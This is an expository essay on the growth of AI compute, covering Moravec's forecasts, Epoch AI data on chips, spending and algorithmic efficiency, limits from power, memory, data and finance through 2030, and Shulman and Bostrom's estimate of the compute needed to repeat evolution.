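This shift to specialised chips matters for Moravec's forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform 10¹⁴ operations per second by about 2030. At the average price-performance of late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chip performs about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. But Moravec noted that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of a specialised one. Dividing the AI chip's speed by ten to allow for this delays his target to around 2032 at the current rate of improvement. Either way, his hardware forecast was close,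 even though the doubling time he saw in the 1990s didn't last.

Moravec also described a period when falling spending limited the computing power available to AI researchers. In the mid-1960s, he recalled, generous defence funding gave them access to machines that cost $10 million. By the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. At his rates of improvement, a dollar bought roughly 7,000 times as much computing by then, but the researchers' machines cost a thousandth as much, which cancelled most of that gain. Computer chess was an exception because its prestige attracted the resources of large companies.

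Spending once slowed the growth of computing power but is now its main cause. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. The electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest of the growth.

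The money comes from customers and investors who expect AI to become more valuable. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This growth is exponential for now, but it depends on people's willingness to pay, which can change much faster than a trend in chip manufacturing.

### The largest run, all chips, and answers for users

Growth in "AI compute" can refer to several quantities, which grow at different rates.

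| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the leading training runs | 5-fold | 5 months | Since 2020 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 2.6-fold | 9 months | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
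| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | Since 2023 |

The largest training run uses only a small part of the world's AI chips. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to around 20 million H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so if all the chips could work together at 40% of their peak speed, they would repeat Grok 4's training in less than 18 hours.

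The largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips because it started as a small share of that supply. If runs grow fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share doubles every year, which cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI also cautions that it has little data on the training of closed models released after early 2025, so the fivefold rate may describe 2020 to 2025 better than 2026.

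The 2.5-fold annual growth in chips sold refers to the capacity added each quarter, not total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that these additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. It sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which includes the 2023 surge, had total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

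AI companies use only part of this capacity to answer users' questions. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025 on inference for its customers and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. A company can shift chips between the two uses, so the compute available to users may grow faster or slower than the total.

Chips can also improve faster at serving users than at arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI calculated the 4.6-fold figure using its Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each involved 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already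 processed and stored, and about 1,000 new ones.

To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights and the stored record of the earlier text from its memory. When that record is long, memory size and speed and the connections between chips can limit the work more than arithmetic does. Blackwell chips improved memory and connections as well as arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 can do eight times the agentic work of an H200, a late version of the previous generation, though its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its estimated agentic capacity.

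The 4.6-fold figure, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, therefore measures what the chips could do if they all ran this one kind of work, not how many requests companies served. When Epoch AI tested the index with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 ran at about half the predicted rate. If the predictions for older chips are more accurate, the true growth was smaller. The jump was also partly a one-off, since Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, to raise agentic capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold.

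Capacity also depends on the length of users' requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models 3.4 million Blackwell chips serving requests with 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input. It concludes that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

### How much better methods save

Better training methods reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, an improvement researchers call algorithmic efficiency. A threefold gain lets a laboratory do with one chip what previously took three, so researchers often multiply efficiency gains by the growth in compute.

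Comparing two of Meta's models gives an estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. Llama 3-8B, released 14 months after LLaMA-65B, scores 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but its slightly larger training compute explains only one or two of those points. Raising the older model's score by the remaining five or so points through compute alone would take two to five times as much compute, so efficiency rose about two- to fourfold a year. The true gain was probably larger, because Meta trained the newer model on far more text than is efficient for its size, to get a small model that was cheap to run.

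A larger comparison gave a similar result. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI analysed more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI uses a rate of threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 work with the Capabilities Index implies that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They credited just under half of progress to compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency has to grow about sixfold to supply the rest. By the same calculation, their wide range for that share would put efficiency growth anywhere from 1.5-fold to about two-million-fold a year, so the data rule out very little at the upper end.

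In December 2025, Aaron Scher published a much higher estimate on LessWrong, of 16- to 60-fold a year. He estimated how much less training compute later models needed to match benchmark scores that the best models had already reached. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, partly because a laboratory can train a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model then benefits from compute used on the larger one, which the calculation leaves out. Developers may also tailor small models to popular benchmarks.

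The estimates therefore differ largely because they measure reductions in the computing needed for different tasks. The threefold figure is for training a model to predict text, the sixfold figure is for doing well on a range of tests, and the 16- to 60-fold figures are for a follower matching an old record. The lower two are more relevant to how fast the frontier can advance.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Dividing by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips leaves three- to sevenfold for better models, better software and lower profit margins together. However, these figures measure the cost of using a model, which laboratories can lower by spending more on training. Epoch AI found that the cost of inference had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold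 a year, depending on the performance milestone chosen.

### Moving along the curve and changing it

Buying more chips lets a laboratory solve harder problems, but it doesn't change how the work grows with difficulty. Many efficiency gains have the same effect. In a brute-force search with 35 choices per step, a fivefold increase in compute every year lets a program look about 0.45 steps further ahead each year. A method that also became three times as efficient every year would add another 0.31 steps, but the depth would still rise by a fixed amount each year.

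Other improvements change how quickly performance rises with compute. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning doubles the depth a program can search with a given amount of compute, and so doubles the depth gained from each later improvement in hardware. A new training method can have a similar effect by improving the exponent in the scaling law. Suppose that the removable error is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute with an old method and to the fifth root with a new one, and that both methods start from the same error with the same compute. Halving the error then takes 64 times the compute with the old method and 32 times with the new one. The new method needs half as much compute as the old one after one halving, and 1/32 as much after five. The advantage would be hard to notice in a laboratory that trained only small models.

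Something like this seems to have happened with language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. In experiments with small models, they could account for only about a tenfold gain. Other inventions described in the literature multiplied that by less than ten, so the total was less than a hundredfold. That is at most 1.5-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the full 22,000-fold gain.

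The researchers then trained models of increasing size and found that most of the inventions helped about equally at every scale. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage increased with scale. By extrapolating this trend to large models, the researchers explained a 6,930-fold gain, most of it due to the transformer. They had to extrapolate because nobody trained an LSTM on the scale of a modern frontier model.

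Ord's view is that better algorithms don't change the exponent of the scaling law. This appears to be right for most of the inventions Gundlach's group tested, but the most valuable one did change the exponent.

So efficiency and hardware are not independent. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, most of the 22,000-fold gain would not have appeared. Hippke found a similar pattern in chess, where modern software lost part of its advantage on very slow machines. Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency gives a reasonable estimate of their combined effect, 15-fold a year, but it doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

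Hardware also affects how quickly researchers discover better methods. They have to test new ideas by training models, and an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look worthless in a small test. Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research and training in 2025 suggests how expensive this work has become, though the figure doesn't separate experiments from the training of finished models. But scarce compute can also encourage researchers to look for savings, as Moravec complained in 1976. Compute, research budgets and the number of researchers have all grown together since 2012, so it is hard to tell how much efficiency would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

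## When power, chips, data and money limit growth

Most of the growth in training compute has come from laboratories buying more chips and running them for longer. Neither trend can continue forever, and shortages of electricity, memory chips or training data could slow the growth sooner. Researchers have forecast such a slowdown for years.

### An early forecast and a later one

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in compute would soon slow and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, and CSET considered it almost certain that developers couldn't keep up that pace. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs congested the connections between processors.

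A 600,000-fold increase over eight years is 5.3-fold a year. Compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the slowdown CSET expected hadn't arrived by early 2025. There is little public data on the largest runs since then. The obstacles CSET identified were real, but companies spent enough to overcome them. CSET also expected researchers to move from "brute-force" methods towards more specialised ones, but the leading laboratories kept building larger general-purpose models.

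Epoch AI was more optimistic in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It estimated the largest training run each obstacle would allow by 2030 and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
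| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Capacity of the links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The forecast leaves some room for slower growth. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 requires a 400-fold increase from the largest known run, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, or threefold growth a year.

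### Electric power

The 2024 study based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so together they need 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The largest power station in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts.

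If a laboratory could get only 3 GW, it could still complete the run by using chips twice as efficient, training for twice as long, or adding a second site. A limit therefore matters only if it caps something that was still growing and that nothing else can replace in time. Even then, progress slows only if better methods don't reduce the need for compute fast enough to compensate.

A later forecast gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. It comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI. They expected compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the efficiency of leading chips to improve by 40% and training runs to lengthen by 10% to 20%. Using the middle of each range, power demand would grow by a factor of

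4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8

each year, near the top of their published range of 2.2 to 2.9. According to S&P Global, frontier runs drew 100 to 150 MW when the paper appeared in August 2025. Starting from 125 MW, the lower growth rate leads to 4 GW by the start of 2030 and the higher one to about 13.5 GW. These figures describe demand, and the forecasters didn't model in detail whether suppliers could meet it.

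So far, supply has kept up with the lower rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. New American power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten years to build. Plants that joined the queue when construction began can't have supplied the new data centres in time, so developers have presumably relied on spare capacity or generated power on site. Spare capacity will be harder to find as they build more.

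Construction plans suggest that the computing capacity of the largest single sites will grow more slowly. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. No planned site would have much more capacity until October 2027, when one was due to reach 2 million, and the largest planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. At that rate the largest site's capacity would double about every ten months, compared with every seven months since August 2024. But developers may add sites or speed up existing plans, and a laboratory can spread one training run over several sites.

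The national supply looks less restrictive. Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* reports EPRI's 2026 estimate that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. If national consumption stayed at its 2023 average of 477 GW, that would be an increase of roughly 20 to 60 GW. The chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel thinks the country can add 20 GW a year and that power "will not be a problem", according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of a podcast. Four years at that rate would add 80 GW, though power plants don't always run at full capacity. The 2024 study also estimated that by 2030 supplying a chip with power would cost only about 40% as much as the chip itself. Local connections therefore seem more likely than national generating capacity to delay the largest runs, especially since EPRI expects data centres to cluster heavily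 in eight states.

### How efficient chips can become

Laboratories with a fixed supply of power can still do more computation as chips become more efficient. Physics limits that improvement for ordinary computers, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at that limit.

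A real operation has to erase more than one bit, so the gap is smaller than that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that a chip has to switch at least 30 transistors for a 4-bit operation. They assumed the work grows with the square of the precision, which gives 480 switches for a 16-bit operation. Even if each switch erased one bit, an H100 would use about 500,000 times the minimum energy.

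Today's chip technology, CMOS, will stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's limit. Reliable switching probably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, and chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry their signals. Accounting for both, Ho and colleagues estimate a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what the H100 achieves. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

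If efficiency improved by 40% a year, as it has for leading AI chips, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's launch in 2022. At 26% a year, the rate for a broader set of chips, it would take about 23 years. The ceiling is therefore unlikely to affect growth before 2030, but it matters for longer forecasts because it sets a minimum price for computation. Even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would power at most about 10²² 16-bit operations, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁹ on H100s.

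A reversible computer might avoid both limits because it keeps enough information to undo each step and so erases nothing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that classical physics sets no known minimum on the energy such computation needs, and that a processor sold in 2012 used a related technique to cut its energy use by 24%. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because chips would need substantial redesign to use them.

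### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers need special equipment to join them in one package. The 2024 study identified packaging and memory as the main constraints on chip production, ahead of processor manufacturing. Epoch AI projected that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the combined speed of the chips produced would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate since 2024 has been 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range.

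About 20 million H100s, working at 40% of their peak speed, could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold roughly that much computing power, spread across many buyers and uses. Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, so the total would have to reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s. If the supply keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass that level in the second half of 2027. Growth of only 38% a year would reach it by the end of 2030. Chip production is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of this size, unless a war or another disaster stops the factories.

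But chips are scarce now. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, although computing equipment normally gets cheaper as it ages. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's capacity had fallen behind demand by April, and paying customers faced usage limits and outages.

Memory may be the part in shortest supply. Patel, who was relaxed about electricity, predicted an "enormous incoming memory crunch". This is one analyst's opinion, reported second-hand, and the rise in rental prices doesn't show which component is short. But the growth rates support his concern. In 2024 one analyst firm expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. If memory grows at that rate while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the memory available for each unit of computing power falls by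 about 40% a year. A shortage would especially hurt AI agents, which depend heavily on memory.

### Communication between chips

The traffic jams that CSET described are still a distant limit. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text in parallel, combine their results and adjust the model's weights before starting the next batch. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size they help training very little. The time each step takes therefore limits how much text a model can process in a training run.

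For example, suppose a laboratory trains one model at data centres across the United States, linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each training step requires signals to travel around the loop twice, which takes about 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model can process 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the forecast for 2030.

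The capacity of the links matters more than the speed of light. Exchanging the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds per step over a single 2024 network switch, which would limit the 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibres at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the links could carry enough data for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

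Delays inside a single site also add up, because the chips must exchange results at each layer of the network. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the forecast run. Different network layouts or larger batches could raise that cap.

### Training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, the data needed for training grows as the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much data each year. In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. That would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grew fourfold a year, laboratories would exhaust the supply around 2029.

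A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. The web may grow by half before 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, but much of its text is low quality. If a laboratory discards 80% of the text and trains on the rest ten times, the effective amount doubles, provided the repetition still helps. Images and video could add 400 trillion tokens, though Epoch AI's estimates of the text equivalent of one image range from 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear how much images improve a model's reasoning. These uncertainties explain the wide range for data in the table.

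If data stopped growing, a laboratory could still enlarge the model, but each increase in size would help less. The Chinchilla formula implies that the model's error can't fall below the floor, E, plus the part due to limited data, B/D^β, however large the model becomes.

Laboratories can use models to write new training material. Epoch AI calculated that generating enough of it might take as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months. Quality is the harder problem, because models trained on too much of their own output can deteriorate. A verifier can remove wrong answers in mathematics and programming but not in most other subjects.

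Since 2024, AI laboratories have become less dependent on web text by shifting to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. This can replace web text where computers can check the answers. In other areas, a shortage of text could still slow progress well before 2030.

### How long a run is worth continuing

A laboratory that wants a model by a certain date can start training now, or wait and do a shorter run with better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline then uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than what will be available at the end. The amount of useful training is proportional to

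L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Then g is ln 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best length would be less than six months.

Training runs will reach this limit on their length around May 2027 if they keep lengthening at the present rate, though Epoch AI's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed a factor of 1.4 to the annual growth in compute. Without that factor, compute would grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. To make up the difference, laboratories would have to multiply their spending on the chips in use at any one time by 3.5 each year instead of 2.5. Of all the limits, this one seems the most likely to take effect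 soon, and it would increase the demand for power and money.

### Money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $300 billion. But the laboratory could use the equipment for other work afterwards. If the equipment lasts five years, nine months of use accounts for about $45 billion of that cost.

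A $45 billion training run would cost roughly as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, as reported by Epoch AI. The company was then raising its spending on compute from about $3 billion a quarter to $6 billion. Anthropic could not comfortably afford such a run today, but a company several times its size could.

The firms that build data centres may run short of money first. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That was more than twenty times Anthropic's revenue, although the equipment lasts for years and also serves other businesses. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined cash flow from operations by the third quarter. To increase spending further, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

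Observers disagree about how soon financing will limit growth. An article in The Information introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies describes capital as the main bottleneck in AI construction. These firms depend heavily on outside finance, so their experience may not apply to the largest laboratories. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic is a favourable example, since its revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter. Axios describes a risk that applies even to successful laboratories. They must often buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, so they can lose money by buying too much or lose customers by buying too little.

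For a few years, the leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so a 20% share grows to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

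If chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar each year, quadrupling the total annually would then require capital spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concluded that this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Investors might then have reason to pay, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and AI that could do much of their work would be worth trillions. Without that acceleration, growth in compute must slow down.

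### If compute grew only as fast as chips improve

Suppose a laboratory's spending stops growing and its compute rises only with price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of compute, it slows by a factor of

ln 5 / ln 1.4 = 4.8

| | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.4 years | 6.8 years |
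| One more step in a search with 35 choices per step | 2.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Halving the removable error, with an exponent of 1/6 | 2.6 years | 12.4 years |

The slowdown would be gradual if the whole industry's spending levelled off, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already had. If yearly additions had been growing 2.5-fold and spending then stayed constant, the total stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. These figures ignore the retirement of old chips.

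Better methods would reduce the slowdown if researchers kept finding them at the same rate. If compute accounts for half of the 14 points a year that the best models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, dividing that half by 4.8 leaves a total gain of about 8.5 points a year, so progress slows by a factor of only 1.6. But researchers need compute to discover and test methods, so their progress might slow too.

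Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this problem. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the exponential growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of E. Because time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

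They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon grew by a factor of about 2.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, with some flattening at the top. The test is limited because they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and neither family includes a current frontier model.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, one forecast puts the arrival of a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for more distant goals because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown begins.

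The projected dates are already outdated. A working month is only about two doublings beyond the horizon in METR's November 2026 update. At the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The faster growth also casts doubt on strict proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth, because horizons are doubling almost twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025, while the growth of training compute has not accelerated comparably. New methods such as reinforcement learning, or heavier use of inference compute, may explain the difference.

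The model is still useful for estimating how much a slowdown would matter. If horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 17 months. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also allow for researchers' labour. With their figures, and staff numbers still growing 1.6-fold a year, the drop from fivefold to 1.4-fold growth in compute would slow progress by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 4.8. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up research enough to overcome a shortage of compute. If it could, the slowdown might be much smaller.

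Ord expected AI progress to slow a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, as the remaining low-compute gains from reinforcement learning ran out. EPRI and Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. These views are compatible to some extent, because Ord was describing how much improvement laboratories get from scaling, while the joint forecast is about how much compute they use. METR's recent results are evidence against any slowing in 2026, but Ord had allowed for time horizons to keep rising as laboratories spent more on inference.

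The limits on run length and the planned sizes of data centres point to somewhat slower growth in compute from about 2027. Growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year only if spending stopped growing, and nobody can say with confidence when that might happen. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level until the start of 2028 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards, laboratories would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2033. If it grew threefold a year from the start of 2028 instead, they would reach that level in late 2029.

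## Whether computers could repeat evolution by brute force

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of how minds work. The purest brute-force route to general AI would copy this process on a computer. A programmer would start with very simple artificial nervous systems, make random changes, test the results, keep the best and repeat. Such programs are called genetic algorithms. Moravec, who claimed in 1976 that AI lacked only computing power, also argued that if evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should soon be able to do the same.

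Evolution searches blindly, but it does not try every possibility. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. By one rough estimate, only 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Natural selection could succeed with so few trials because it kept partial improvements, just as a thief could quickly open a combination lock that clicked whenever one dial was right. Whether computers could repeat evolution depends on how much computation even this kind of search would need.

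### Counting neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. They started from the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip much of what evolution did earlier. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Creating a new variant takes little computation, but testing it may mean simulating its brain as it grows, learns and acts, so they counted neurons instead of animals.

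About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom gave each of them 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to include all other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run means simulating these neurons a billion times faster than they work in nature. This requires 10³⁴ times the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron in real time, which depends on how much of the neuron's detail must be simulated.

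| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, treated abstractly | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, but the low end looks like a mistake, because their own factors multiply to at least 10³⁴.

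The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, or doubling every two years. At that pace, the fastest supercomputer would reach 10³¹ FLOP/s after a century and 10³⁴ after another 20 years. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a century of Moore's law would not be enough, and the correction strengthens their case.

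They expected larger or more specialised machines to add only a few more orders of magnitude. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second, two million times the K computer's speed, though at lower precision. Moore's law accounts for about a hundredfold of that increase, and specialised chips and heavy spending account for most of the rest. The total would still have to grow 500 billion times larger to reach 10³⁴.

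A deliberate search for intelligence could require much less computation than natural selection, which was not directed at intelligence. Selection also acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Larger brains need more food and take longer to mature, so evolution often favoured smaller ones. Shulman and Bostrom thought a programmer could avoid such waste, but the feasibility of the whole approach depends on how much computation this would save, and they could not tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

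### How lucky evolution may have been

The estimate also assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence may not be evidence for this, although people tend to think it is. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everybody who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is called an observation selection effect.

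If the true chance of success were one in a million, a programmer would need about a million times as much compute to expect one success. That would add less than nine years to the wait if compute grew fivefold a year, and about 41 years if it grew 1.4-fold. If the chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no plausible amount of growth would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if drawn at random from all observers of some relevant kind. All of those observers would find that evolution had succeeded, so its success doesn't favour either case. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many inhabited planets, this assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh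 almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable, so they also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the Self-Indication Assumption.

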